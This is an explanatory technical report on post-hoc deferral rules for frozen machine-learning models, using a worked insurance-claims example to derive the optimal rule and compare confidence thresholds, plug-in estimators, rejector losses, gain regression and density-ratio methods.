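# Post-hoc deferral rules for frozen foundation models

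## What is a deferral rule on a frozen model?

A deferral rule is a function that decides, case by case, whether a machine-learning model handles a case itself or passes it to a person or to a larger model that costs more to run. Research on such rules is called "learning to defer", and it grew out of older work on classifiers that can decline to answer. Some developers train the model and the rule together. Many organisations are unable or unwilling to change their model's weights (the numbers set by training), so they have to add the rule afterwards, which is called post-hoc or two-stage deferral.

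### A model that reads insurance claims

Suppose an insurer uses a model to approve or refuse car damage claims but would rather leave some of them to a clerk. The model is the acting model, which research papers also call the predictor, the classifier or the base model. The clerk is the expert, the field's term for whoever receives a deferred case, even though clerks make mistakes too. The deferral rule, or "rejector" in many papers, takes the claim as input and returns 0 if the model should decide and 1 if the clerk should. The deferral rate is the share of claims that go to the clerk.

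A simple deferral rule can use just two thresholds. Suppose the model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be valid. The insurer refuses claims below 0.1, pays those above 0.9 and sends the rest to the clerk. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) describe this scheme in *Predict Responsibly* and point out that a developer can fit the two thresholds to an existing model. More elaborate rules use the claim itself as well as the score, because a clerk may be good at some kinds of claim and poor at others, and the score carries no information about that.

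Under a deferral rule, either the model or the clerk decides each claim. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and machines, distinguishes this from human oversight, where a person sees every answer the machine gives and accepts or overrules it. Nobody looks at the claims that the model keeps, so its confident mistakes go uncorrected. The clerk decides deferred claims independently and may know things that the model does not, for instance after phoning the garage. In the set-up used by Madras and colleagues, the rule has to choose whether to defer before anyone has seen the expert's extra information.

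The expert can be a human or another model. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, treat routing hard inputs from a small model to a large one as the same problem as deferring to a human. The mathematics is the same, although human experts and large models differ considerably in price and in how easy it is to collect their answers.

### The deferral loss

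To compare rules, one needs a single number for how well the whole system does. That number is the deferral loss. In words: on the claims that the model keeps, count the model's mistakes; on the claims that go to the clerk, count the clerk's mistakes and add a fixed price for each consultation; then average over all claims. Soen and colleagues write it in a form equivalent to this:

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[(1-r(x))\,\ell(h(x),y)+r(x)\,\ell(m,y)\big]+c\cdot P(r(x)=1)$$

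Here *x* is a case and *y* is its correct answer. The model's answer is *h(x)*, the expert's is *m*, and the deferral rule's output is *r(x)*, which is 0 or 1. The loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. 𝔼 is the average over incoming cases, *P(r(x)=1)* is the deferral rate, and *c* is the deferral cost, the penalty for one consultation.

Suppose the model alone would get 80 of 1,000 claims wrong, a loss of 0.080. The clerk alone would get 40 wrong, and with a penalty of 0.02 for each consultation, the loss would be 0.040 + 0.020 = 0.060. If a rule sends 200 difficult claims to the clerk, the model gets 20 of its 800 wrong and the clerk gets 10 of the 200 wrong. The loss is then 30/1,000 for mistakes plus 0.02 × 0.2 for consultations, or 0.034. This is lower than the loss for either alone because the 200 deferred claims contained 60 of the model's 80 mistakes, and the clerk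 handled most of those 60 correctly.

The cost *c* sets how much a consultation counts relative to a mistake. At 0.02, fifty consultations weigh as much as one wrong decision. The insurer has to choose this figure, because no experiment can supply it. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) lets the cost of a deferral depend on the case, the correct answer and the expert's decision, so wrongly paying a very large claim can count for more than wrongly paying a small one. With several experts, each has its own cost, and the rule chooses among the experts and the model.

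An insurer that finds it hard to put a price on a mistake can start from the deferral rate instead. If its clerks have time for 200 of every 1,000 claims, the rule should make the best use of that time. This is often the more natural starting point because the insurer already knows its staffing.

### Abstaining is not the same as deferring

Older work on reject options, also called abstention or learning to reject, has a simpler objective. The model may decline to answer, and each refusal adds a fixed penalty. The objective has no term for the expert's mistakes because it ignores what happens to a case after the model declines it.

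Changing only the clerk shows the effect of that omission. Suppose the 200 deferred claims are mostly of a type that the clerk handles badly, and the clerk gets 70 of them wrong where the model would have got 60 wrong. The deferral loss rises to 90/1,000 + 0.004 = 0.094, which is worse than letting the model decide everything. An abstention objective with a penalty of 0.07 per refusal is 0.034 with either clerk, because it has no term for the clerk's errors.

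Madras and colleagues make the same point with a medical case. A model that looks for melanoma is unreliable on the non-pigmented form of the disease, so an abstention rule would send those patients to a doctor. If the doctor is even less accurate on that form, the patients are better off with the uncertain model. If the doctor is very good, the model should hand over even cases about which it is fairly confident. A less biased model should also defer fewer cases from a group that the person downstream judges unfairly.

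Madras and colleagues prove that deferral reduces to abstention with an adjusted penalty if the expert's loss is the same on every case. For example, deferring to a clerk who errs on 5 percent of claims of every type, with a penalty of 0.02 per consultation, is equivalent to abstaining with a fixed penalty of 0.07. Abstention is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the expert is nearly perfect or about equally fallible on all cases. How often real clerks or models meet that condition is an empirical question.

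The penalty for refusing to answer also works differently from the penalty for deferring. In *Learning with Rejection*, Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri note that with two possible answers, a refusal penalty of one half or more removes any reason to refuse, because a random guess is wrong only half the time, while a penalty of zero makes it optimal to refuse everything. A deferral penalty of zero doesn't make it optimal to defer everything, because the clerk's mistakes still count and the rule still has to keep the claims on which the model is more likely to be right.

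### Two ways to build the system

In one-stage design, or joint training, the developer trains the acting model and the deferral rule on one objective. Mozannar and Sontag's method needs only two changes to ordinary training. The developer adds a third output, "defer", to the insurer's model, which could previously only approve or refuse, and replaces the usual training loss with one that takes the clerk's past decisions into account. The new loss is a surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the deferral loss, which computers cannot minimise directly. Training can then improve the model's accuracy on the claims that the clerk gets wrong, at the expense of its accuracy on those that the clerk gets right.

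In a two-stage design, a developer first trains the acting model in the ordinary way, perhaps for other purposes and without any particular expert in mind. The model's weights then stay fixed, which makes it a frozen model. In the second stage someone, often a different organisation, collects cases, records how the model and the expert each answered, and uses these records to learn only the deferral rule.

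| | One-stage (joint) | Two-stage (post-hoc) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | For each training case: the input, the correct answer and the expert's decision | For a separate and possibly much smaller set of cases: the input, the correct answer, the model's answer and the expert's decision |
| Access | The model's weights, the training code and the computing power to train the model | The model's answers; its scores or internal features help where they are available |
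| What training changes | The model and the rule | The rule only |
| If the expert changes | Train again, or live with a model fitted to the old expert | Fit the rule again |

Both designs need the expert's decisions, and Mozannar and Sontag assume that one is recorded for every case in the sample. An insurer whose clerks have seen only difficult claims has no record of how they do on routine ones, and will have to pay them to decide some. The second-stage cases should also be new to the model. A model usually makes fewer mistakes on its training data than on new data, so a rule fitted to the training data would defer too little.

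In their early paper, Madras and colleagues use "two-stage" to mean that when a case arrives, the model acts first and the person second. In later work and in this report, the term refers to two stages of training.

### From Chow to pretrained models

The idea began with machines that read print. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow considered characters blurred by worn type and electrical noise. He assigned weights to errors, refusals and correct readings, and derived the system with the lowest expected risk. As an alternative, he minimised the error rate for a given rate of refusals. His later paper, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for refusing and a general relation between the two rates. For decades, most reject options applied a threshold to the score of an already trained model. In 2016, Cortes,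 DeSalvo and Mohri instead learned a predictor and a separate rejection function at the same time. A year later, Madras and colleagues included the expert's mistakes in the objective and named the approach learning to defer. Mozannar and Sontag then introduced a joint surrogate loss for problems with any number of possible answers, which provably leads to the best rule when there is enough data and the model is flexible enough.

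Research specifically on two-stage deferral followed the arrival of large pretrained models. In *A Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer Approach for Multi-Task Learning*, Montreuil, Yeo and colleagues (2025) credit Narasimhan and colleagues with the first formal treatment, in 2022. In the doctoral thesis *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) calls the two-stage case crucial in practice and develops much of its theory. The procedure itself is older. Cortes and colleagues had already mentioned work on prediction under a budget that learned a classifier, fixed it and only then learned when to reject. They set that work aside because it led to quite a different loss function.

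### Who cannot retrain, and why

The clearest case of a frozen model is one that a customer reaches through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns the model's output. The weights are on the provider's computers, so our insurer can change only what it sends and what it does with the answers. Montreuil and colleagues list closed models among the reasons for two-stage work. API access varies a good deal, and even a provider that offers some fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) controls which objective the customer may train on.

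An organisation can download an open model's weights and still be unable to train it. Montreuil and colleagues observe that most users lack the computing power to fine-tune large models from end to end. A hospital or a small insurer may also have nobody on staff who has ever done it.

The laboratory that built the model has the weights and hardware to retrain it, but Soen and colleagues say that retraining modern pretrained models may be prohibitively expensive. Retraining also changes the model, so the laboratory has to repeat its accuracy and safety tests before release, including tests of abilities unrelated to deferral. In addition, one model usually serves many customers, whose experts differ. Weights adapted to an insurer's clerks would suit a law firm's reviewers badly, whereas giving each customer a separate deferral rule is cheap.

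Laboratories revise their models often, and they can include deferral in the training objective when they do. Between revisions, though, a laboratory's own product teams are in much the same position as outside customers, because they have to use the model as it is.

Freezing the model fixes *h* in the deferral loss, and therefore which claims the model gets wrong. Only *r* remains to be chosen. A good rule can send many of those claims to a clerk who will get them right, but a claim that both the model and the clerk would get wrong stays wrong whichever of them receives it.

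## Which rule is best when the model cannot change?

When the model is fixed, the best rule defers a case to the expert if the model's chance of error exceeds the expert's by more than the deferral cost. No rule that uses the same information about the case has a lower deferral loss, regardless of how well the developer trained the model.

### Where the rule comes from

Write *e_model(x)* for the probability that the model's answer on case *x* is wrong, and *e_expert(x)* for the same probability for the expert. These are probabilities because two claims that look identical on paper can have different correct answers, and because two clerks may decide the same claim differently. The deferral loss then rearranges into

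$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[e_{\text{model}}(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,\big(e_{\text{expert}}(x)+c-e_{\text{model}}(x)\big)\big]$$

The first term is the average error of a model that decides everything. The rule *r* does not appear in it, so no choice of rule can change it. The second term collects something only from deferred cases: the expert's chance of error, plus the price of the consultation, minus the model's chance of error, which the system no longer bears. Sending one claim to the clerk has no effect on the loss from any other claim, so the insurer can settle each claim separately. It should defer exactly those claims for which the inner bracket is negative:

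$$r^*(x)=1\ \text{ if }\ e_{\text{model}}(x)-e_{\text{expert}}(x)>c,\quad\text{and}\quad r^*(x)=0\ \text{ otherwise}$$

The difference on the left is the gain from deferring the case. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) proves the result for any fixed model and any loss function, so an insurer could measure mistakes in euros and replace the error probabilities with expected losses. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives it for a classifier that can call another that uses more compute, extending Mozannar and Sontag's earlier result for a deferral cost of zero. If the gain equals the cost, both choices give the same loss.

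With several experts, the best rule sends each case to the one with the lowest expected cost, as *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) sets out for the two-stage setting. The model can be one of the candidates, with a consultation cost of zero.

### Three types of claim

The numbers in this example are invented. The insurer's claims fall into three types, and a consultation costs 0.05. Type A covers routine dents. Type B covers damage that is hard to judge from photographs, but the clerk can phone the garage. Type C covers disputed accidents without witnesses, where the clerk has barely more information than the model.

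| Type | Share of claims | Model's error | Clerk's error | Gain | Gain minus cost | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4% | 3% | 0.01 | −0.04 | Keep |
| B | 25% | 20% | 5% | 0.15 | +0.10 | Defer |
| C | 15% | 40% | 38% | 0.02 | −0.03 | Keep |

Deferring to the clerk lowers the loss only for type B. Out of 10,000 claims, the model alone gets 1,340 wrong: 240 of type A, 500 of type B and 600 of type C. If the clerk takes type B, the mistakes there fall from 500 to 125 and the total falls to 965, so the error rate drops from 13.4% to 9.65%. Consultations add 0.05 × 0.25 = 0.0125, so the deferral loss is 0.109, compared with 0.134 without deferral.

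Although the clerk makes fewer errors than the model on all three types of claim, sending the clerk every claim is still a bad idea. It would cut the error to 8.75%, but the 0.05 penalty for each deferred claim would bring the deferral loss to 0.1375, slightly worse than using the model alone.

Any consultation cost from 0.02 up to just under 0.15 leads to the same rule. The rule is more sensitive to how the insurer weighs the model's mistakes against the clerk's. *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019) allows for an organisation that regards a machine's mistake as worse than a person's by multiplying the machine's errors by a constant. If the insurer counts a mistake by the model as one and a half mistakes by the clerk, the gain on type C rises from 0.02 to 0.22, and the clerk should take those claims too, while type A stays with the model.

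### A cap instead of a price

If the insurer starts from its clerks' capacity instead of a price, the problem is to prevent as many mistakes as possible while deferring at most a share *b* of all claims. Write *g(x)* for the gain. The usual method for such problems, a Lagrange multiplier, attaches a provisional price τ to each consultation and looks for the price at which the cap holds. For any given τ, the insurer minimises

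$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x)\,(\tau-g(x))\big]-\tau b$$

This has the same form as before, with τ in place of *c*, and the same argument solves it: defer when *g(x)* > τ. To find the right τ, start at zero and raise it until the share of claims with a gain above τ no longer exceeds *b*. Okati and colleagues give the threshold as the τ ≥ 0 that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau b+\max(g(x)-\tau,\,0)\big]$$

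The insurer could rank all claims by gain and work down the list until the clerks' time runs out. It should stop if it reaches claims with a gain of zero or less, even if the clerks have time left.

Capping deferrals at 25% in the example gives a threshold between 0.02 and 0.15, so the clerks get type B, as they did at a deferral cost of 0.05. More generally, Jitkrittum and colleagues state that, under mild conditions on the distribution of cases, every deferral rate has a matching deferral cost that leads to the same solution.

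The mild conditions rule out groups of cases with exactly the same gain, but the example consists of such groups. With a cap of 10%, the formula puts the threshold at 0.15, which is the gain on every type B claim. A rule that defers only claims strictly above the threshold then defers nothing, and a rule that includes the threshold defers 25% and breaks the cap. Sending the clerks a random two-fifths of type B claims solves the problem. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) reaches the same conclusion about classifiers that can refuse to answer, which need random choice only for cases exactly at the threshold. Real cases rarely tie in this way because their estimated gains usually vary continuously.

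The equivalence also depends on the mix of cases staying the same. If a hailstorm doubles the share of type B, a rule with a fixed price sends twice as many of those claims to the clerks. Under a fixed cap, the threshold rises instead, and the model decides claims that the clerks would have handled better. An insurer that fitted a threshold to a cap in quiet months therefore needs to revisit it when the claims change.

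### Chow's rule as a special case

Madras and colleagues proved that deferral reduces to abstention when the expert has the same chance of error, ε, on every case. The best rule is then Chow's rule for refusing to answer, which is to defer when *e_model(x)* > *c* + ε. For two possible answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this rule as two thresholds on the probability of yes, which are 0.2 and 0.8 when the penalty for refusing is 0.2. Some recent authors, including Soen and colleagues, also use the name "Chow's rule" for the general rule with a fallible expert.

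The rule for refusals also takes the same form whether the organisation sets a price or a cap. Franc and colleagues add a third formulation, in which the organisation sets the highest error rate it will tolerate among the cases the model keeps, then keeps as many as it can. All three lead to a threshold on the model's expected loss. The result holds for any fixed classifier, so it applies to a frozen model even if that model is far from the best possible. However, a cap on the error among kept claims does not count the clerks' mistakes, so it may not be what the insurer wants.

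Chow's rule is best when the expert is perfect or equally fallible on every case, but it can also be best when the expert's error varies. Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that a threshold on the model's chance of being right gives the same trade-off between errors and deferrals as the best rule, provided that both rank the cases in the same order. Suppose the clerk's chance of error on each claim is half the model's. The clerk's error then varies from claim to claim, but the gain from deferring is always half the model's error, so the claims the model is most likely to get wrong still gain the most from deferral.

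### Low confidence does not mean a better expert

The three types don't meet that condition, because their order is C, B, A by the model's chance of error but B, C, A by gain.

Suppose the insurer has the same 25% budget but defers the claims on which the model is least confident, and that the confidence scores are perfectly calibrated. The clerks get all 1,500 type C claims, then 1,000 of the 2,500 type B claims. The consultations on type C prevent 30 mistakes, and those on type B prevent 150. The system's error rate falls to 11.6%, compared with 9.65% under the best rule for the same number of consultations, so deferring by confidence achieves less than half of the possible benefit.

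| Share deferred | Error, largest gain first | Error, least confident first |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| 15% | 11.15% | 13.1% |
| 25% | 9.65% | 11.6% |
| 40% | 9.35% | 9.35% |
| 100% | 8.75% | 8.75% |

At 40% both orders have sent types B and C to the clerks, and the difference disappears. Deferring by confidence therefore does the most damage when the expert's time is scarce, because it sends the hopeless cases first. An insurer that can defer 40% of cases loses little by using it, with a deferral loss of 0.1135 compared with the best possible 0.109.

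Confidence is misleading in type C cases. The model is unsure because the evidence is poor, but the evidence is just as poor for the clerk. Soen and colleagues make the same point about ambiguity, which is a reason to defer only where it favours the expert.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with image classifiers whose weights stayed fixed. In one experiment, a small network trained on every category of the ImageNet photo collection could defer to a larger network. When the larger network had also trained on every category, deferring based on the small network's confidence worked nearly as well as comparing both networks' confidence. The researchers then made the larger network a dog specialist by training it on all the dog pictures but only 4% or 2% of the others. The rule based on the small network's confidence now did clearly worse than the comparison, because it kept sending the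 specialist pictures of other things. The comparison serves only as a benchmark here because it requires running the larger network on every picture, which defeats the purpose of having a small one.

A second experiment reproduces type C almost exactly. The researchers randomly labeled the training images for 10 or 25 of the 100 categories in CIFAR-100. Neither network could learn those categories, so the small one had low confidence on them and the larger one did no better. Deferral by confidence used much of its deferral budget on these images. Rules fitted to both networks' past performance learned not to defer them, and were more accurate over a wide range of deferral rates. Where both networks were generalists, plain confidence was hard to beat. All of these networks are small by current standards and the failures were engineered, so the experiments show that the problem can occur but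 give little evidence of how often it does.

Medical data without any engineered failure support the same conclusion. Raghu and colleagues studied photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes. A doctor grading alone was wrong about 5.5% of the time and the neural network about 4%, but the doctors were less likely to be wrong on about 5% of the photographs. The researchers ranked the photographs by predicted doctor error minus predicted network error and gave the network those on which its advantage was largest. At the best split, the error fell to roughly 3.5%, partly because the doctors used the time saved to give extra opinions on the remaining photographs. Ranking by the network's uncertainty alone also beat the network or the doctors working alone, but by less.

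### When experts disagree with each other

So far the clerk has been one person with one chance of error on each type of claim. A real insurer has many clerks, and a deferred claim goes to whoever is free, so the rule should use the chance that a randomly chosen clerk is wrong. If seven clerks in ten would approve a certain valid claim, that chance is 0.3. A rule built on the majority answer would treat the expert as infallible on that claim, because the majority is right.

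Okati and colleagues prove a version of this for numerical answers and squared error. If experts disagree on some cases, replacing their individual answers with the average answer biases the estimated loss downwards. Say a repair costs €1,000, and half the clerks estimate €800 and half €1,200. The average estimate is right, although every clerk is off by €200. The insurer should therefore calculate each clerk's loss and then average the losses. It should use the average answer only if it will actually ask a panel and average their answers.

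This makes the data more expensive, because measuring disagreement on a case requires answers from several people. Okati and colleagues tested on tweets with three to five human labels each and galaxy images with more than thirty, and they say that few public datasets have enough labels of this kind.

### Why nobody can compute the best rule

The best rule needs the probability that the model is wrong on a given claim and the probability that the clerk is wrong. When a new claim arrives, the insurer knows neither, because it doesn't have the correct answer and the clerk has not seen the claim yet. The insurer can look up who was right on past claims with known outcomes, but Okati and colleagues point out that this is impossible for an unseen case. Jitkrittum and colleagues call the best rule a "theoretical construct".

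Past outcomes would also set too high a standard for a rule. Someone who knew every outcome in advance would defer only the claims that the model gets wrong and the clerk gets right. If the two made their mistakes independently within each type, deferring about 1,080 of the 10,000 claims in the example this way would leave about 260 mistakes, compared with 965 under the best rule. No rule can get that low using only the claim's type. The best rule depends on the information available. Knowing whether the garage kept the damaged parts, for example, might separate the type C claims that the clerk can settle from those that nobody can.

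The insurer still has to estimate how likely the model and the clerk are to be wrong. The model supplies a score, although Raghu and colleagues had to correct their network's scores before using them as probabilities. The clerk supplies nothing until asked, so the insurer has to infer the clerk's chance of error on a new claim from past decisions on similar claims. Small gains are especially hard to measure. Suppose the insurer has both the model's and the clerk's answers for 200 old claims of type C. If their mistakes are independent, the estimated gain has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, while the true gain is only 3 points below the cost of a consultation. In roughly a quarter of such samples, the insurer would wrongly conclude that type C should go to the clerk. In Raghu and colleagues' study, ranking the photographs by the true difference in error did significantly better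 than ranking them by the predicted difference. They could calculate the true difference only because a panel had settled the correct answers.

The estimates need not be precise everywhere. For refusals, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* observes that it is enough to know which side of the threshold a probability is on, and the same is true of the gain. Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a wrong decision about a case increases the loss by exactly the distance between the case's gain and the deferral cost. For example, sending a type C claim to the clerk by mistake adds 0.03 to the loss on that claim, while leaving a type B claim with the model adds 0.10. An insurer with few old claims to learn from should therefore worry most about missing type B.

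## How is the rule learned?

Post-hoc methods use records of past cases to predict whether deferring a new case would gain more than the consultation costs. They differ mainly in which quantity they estimate.

| Method | Records needed for each past case | What the developer fits | Defer when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | The model's scores | Only the threshold | The model's confidence is below the threshold |
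| Plug-in rule | The model's scores, the expert's answer, the correct answer | The expert's chance of error | The model's estimated error exceeds the expert's by more than the price |
| Direct training | Both answers and the correct answer | A score for the decision itself | The score is above zero |
| Regression on the gain | Both answers and the correct answer | The gain | The estimated gain exceeds the price |
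| Density ratio | Both answers (or both sets of scores) and the correct answer | How typical a case is of the model's successes compared with the expert's | The ratio is below a threshold |

### A threshold on the model's confidence

The simplest method defers a case when the probability the model gives its chosen answer falls below a threshold. Some systems instead use the entropy of all the probabilities, which measures how widely the model spreads them. For example, an insurer whose clerks can take 25% of claims can run the model on a few thousand recent claims and set the threshold so that the model's confidence falls below it on a quarter of them. This requires neither correct answers nor records of the clerks' decisions, so the insurer can do it on the first day.

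Setting the threshold from a price per deferral is harder, because Chow's rule gives the right threshold only if answers reported at 90% confidence are correct nine times in ten. The method also needs a model that reports probabilities. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) point out in *Regression with Multi-Expert Deferral* that a predicted number, such as a repair cost in euros, does not show how confident the model is.

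Jitkrittum and colleagues found that confidence fails when the cases in use differ from the training data, as well as with specialist experts and noisy labels. They trained a small and a larger network on a version of CIFAR-100 with 500 images in each common category and 50 in each rare one, then tested both on an equal mix. The larger network did better on the rare categories. A rule fitted to both networks' results learned to defer images from those categories, and its advantage over confidence became clearer as the researchers raised the number of rare categories from none to 50 and then 75.

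However, fitting a rule is not always worthwhile. If the expert is a model whose probabilities are already correct, predicting its confidence means predicting the same thing the acting model was trained to predict, and a small extra network is unlikely to do it better. Fitting also does not help if the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the information available to the rule. For example, if clerks err mostly when they are tired and the rule has no information about their shifts, the best available estimate of a clerk's chance of error is the same for every claim, so the insurer is back to using a confidence threshold.

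### Estimating the two errors separately

A plug-in rule takes the formula for the best rule and puts estimates in place of the unknown probabilities. If π*ᵧ(x)* is the estimated probability that *y* is the correct answer and ε*(x)* is the expert's estimated chance of error, the rule defers when

$$1-\max_y \pi_y(x)>\varepsilon(x)+c$$

In *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues call their version threshold correction. They trained a single network with an ordinary classification loss and an extra yes-or-no output that predicts whether the expert will be right. They left the cost of consulting the expert out of training because existing joint losses train the model poorly when that cost is above zero. Instead, they added it afterwards, when comparing the network's confidence in its own answer with its estimate of whether the expert will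 be right.

An insurer with a frozen model can make the same comparison by using the model's own scores for π and fitting only ε. To fit ε, the insurer trains a small classifier on past claims to predict whether the clerk will be wrong.

The weak point is that errors in either estimate directly affect the decision. Suppose the model is overconfident and reports 95% confidence on type B claims, although it gets 20% of them wrong. The insurer then compares an estimated model error of 0.05 with 0.10 (the clerk's 5% error rate plus a deferral penalty of 0.05) and leaves all of these claims to the model. Since type B is the only type worth deferring, this miscalibration eliminates the system's benefit. The remedy is to check the model's scores against held-out claims and correct them before use.

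If the expert is a larger model, its scores can replace the correct answers. In a method they call MaxProb, Jitkrittum and colleagues fit a small network to predict the larger model's confidence from the smaller model's outputs. They then subtract the smaller model's own confidence and compare the difference with the penalty for deferring. MaxProb works from unlabelled cases, which are usually easy to get, but it assumes the larger model's confidence is accurate. It doesn't work with an expert, such as a clerk, who gives a decision without a probability.

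### Training the decision directly

Since only the side of the threshold matters, Narasimhan and colleagues also train a rule on the decision itself, with the model's outputs frozen. Let *s(x)* be a score, with a positive score meaning "defer". With the model's answer *h(x)*, the expert's answer *m* and the price *c* as before, their rejector loss for one case is

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\varphi(s(x))+\big(c+\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]\big)\,\varphi(-s(x)),\qquad \varphi(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

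The bold **1** equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The function φ is small for large positive inputs, so each mistake by the model pushes the score up, and the price and the clerk's mistakes push it down. With a price of 0.05, the four possible outcomes of an old claim have these weights:

| Model | Clerk | Weight towards deferring | Weight towards keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
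| Right | Right | 0 | 0.05 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 0.05 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 1.05 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 1.05 |

Averaged over many similar claims, the weight towards deferring is the model's chance of error, and the weight towards keeping is the clerk's chance of error plus the price. Setting the derivative of the average loss to zero gives the best score:

$$s^*(x)=\log\frac{e_{\text{model}}(x)}{e_{\text{expert}}(x)+c}$$

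This value is positive exactly when the best rule defers. It is log(0.20/0.10) = 0.69 for type B, −0.69 for type A and −0.07 for type C. Type C's value is so close to zero that a small sample could easily give it the wrong sign. This is partly because claims that both the model and the clerk got wrong contribute large weights in both directions, which nearly cancel and mostly add noise.

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Predictor-Rejector Multi-Class Abstention*, derived almost the same loss for a model that may refuse to answer. With the sign changed to match the score above (their positive scores mean "keep"), it is

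$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\Phi(s(x))+c\,\Phi(-s(x))$$

where Φ may be the logistic function φ, an exponential or another function of that general shape. The expert's mistakes are missing because the problem is abstention. In their 2024 paper on regression, the same researchers let the cost include the expert's loss and replaced the indicator of a mistake with any bounded loss, such as the squared error of a repair estimate.

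For classification, it matters that the first term counts actual mistakes. The smooth loss from the model's own training is 0.51 for a correct answer given with 60% probability, so using it instead would push the rule towards deferring a claim that the model got right. Mao and colleagues warn that their guarantee may fail if a smooth loss replaces the count.

In the 2024 paper, Mao and colleagues also say that the earlier post-hoc methods, including those of Narasimhan and colleagues, do not apply to an existing model trained in the ordinary way. This is a fair description of the published recipe, whose first stage trains the network on the expert's decisions, but it is too strong a claim about the rejector loss. Narasimhan and colleagues show that the minimiser of this loss depends only on the two average costs, whatever the fixed classifier is, so an insurer can use the loss with a model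 trained without any clerk's decisions.

Narasimhan and colleagues found that direct training did better than threshold correction on an artificial problem with points in a plane, where the acting model could only draw a straight line and so could not estimate probabilities reliably. Threshold correction did slightly better on the photo collections CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with neural networks and an expert that specialised in some categories. An insurer therefore has some reason to prefer threshold correction if it trusts its model's scores, and should otherwise train the decision directly.

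### Regression on the gain

Suppose the insurer goes through its old claims and labels each one +1 if only the clerk was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise. The average label over similar claims is the gain. Least-squares regression estimates averages, so a regression fitted to these labels estimates the gain directly. Jitkrittum and colleagues call this regression target Diff-01.

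1. Choose claims that the model did not see in training, including routine ones. Run the model on each and store its answer and scores. Have a clerk decide each claim without knowing the outcome.
2. Split the claims at random into 3,000 for fitting, 1,000 for setting the threshold and 1,000 for a final test.
3. For each fitting claim, compute the target *z*, which is 1 if the clerk was right and 0 otherwise, minus 1 if the model was right and 0 otherwise.
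4. Fit a small network *g* by least squares to predict *z* from the model's scores, adding details of the claim if they help.
5. Compute *g* for the 1,000 threshold claims. With a price, use the price as the threshold, or the value that gives the lowest deferral loss on these claims. With a cap of 25%, use the value that a quarter of them exceed, but never go below zero.
6. Measure the deferral loss on the test claims. Compare it with the loss of the model alone and of a confidence threshold at the same deferral rate.
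7. For each new claim, run the model, compute *g* and send the claim to a clerk if *g* is above the threshold.

With a cap, step 5 uses only the values of *g*, so the insurer can reset the threshold every month from claims that nobody has settled yet. In step 7, the clerk's answer is needed only after the decision to defer. Jitkrittum and colleagues used a three-layer network whose only input was the acting model's output probabilities, so computing *g* took far less computation than running either model.

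This method can overfit, meaning that the rule matches chance patterns in the fitting data and then does badly on new cases. The targets are very noisy. If the model and the clerk make their mistakes independently, 19% of type B claims have a target of +1, 4% have −1 and 77% have 0. The average is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.46, about three times as large. A flexible network can lower its squared error on the fitting data by memorising which claims happened to have a target of +1.

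Jitkrittum and colleagues saw the rule overfit when they gave their dog specialist 8% of the non-dog pictures, which made the difference between the networks harder to predict than at 2% or 4%. The rule did well on its training data but much worse on the test set, even though its hidden layers had only 64 and 16 units.

The same researchers tried a smoother target called Diff-Prob, the difference between the probabilities that the two networks give to the correct answer. This target requires an expert that reports probabilities. They fitted a model to it by minimizing absolute error, which estimates a median, so the model's output may not equal the average gain even with unlimited data.

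### Comparing two reweighted archives

Soen and colleagues turn deferral into a different classification problem. In effect, they make two copies of the insurer's archive of old claims. Claims the model got wrong count for less in the model's copy, and claims the clerk got wrong count for less in the clerk's copy. A classifier learns to tell which copy a claim came from. A new claim goes to the clerk if it looks more like the clerk's copy.

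Each copy approximates what they call an ideal distribution, which is the version of the data on which the model (or the expert) has a low loss without straying too far from the real mix of cases. For a common measure of distance between distributions, the weight of a case works out as exp(−loss/γ). The temperature γ controls how severely a mistake counts against a case. At γ = 0.5, the value in their main experiments, a correct answer has a weight of 1 and a wrong one has a weight of 0.135. The training loss is

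$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\ell(h(x),y)/\gamma}\,\lambda(s(x),+1)+e^{-\ell(m,y)/\gamma_e}\,\lambda(s(x),-1)\big]$$

where λ is a loss for yes-or-no classification, such as squared error, and γₑ is the expert's temperature. A high score means that the claim resembles the model's copy, so the insurer defers claims with low scores.

For losses of 0 and 1, the ratio that the classifier estimates is easy to calculate. Write *k* for 1 − exp(−1/γ) and *kₑ* for the same quantity with the expert's temperature. Then

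$$\rho(x)=\frac{1-k\,e_{\text{model}}(x)}{1-k_e\,e_{\text{expert}}(x)}$$

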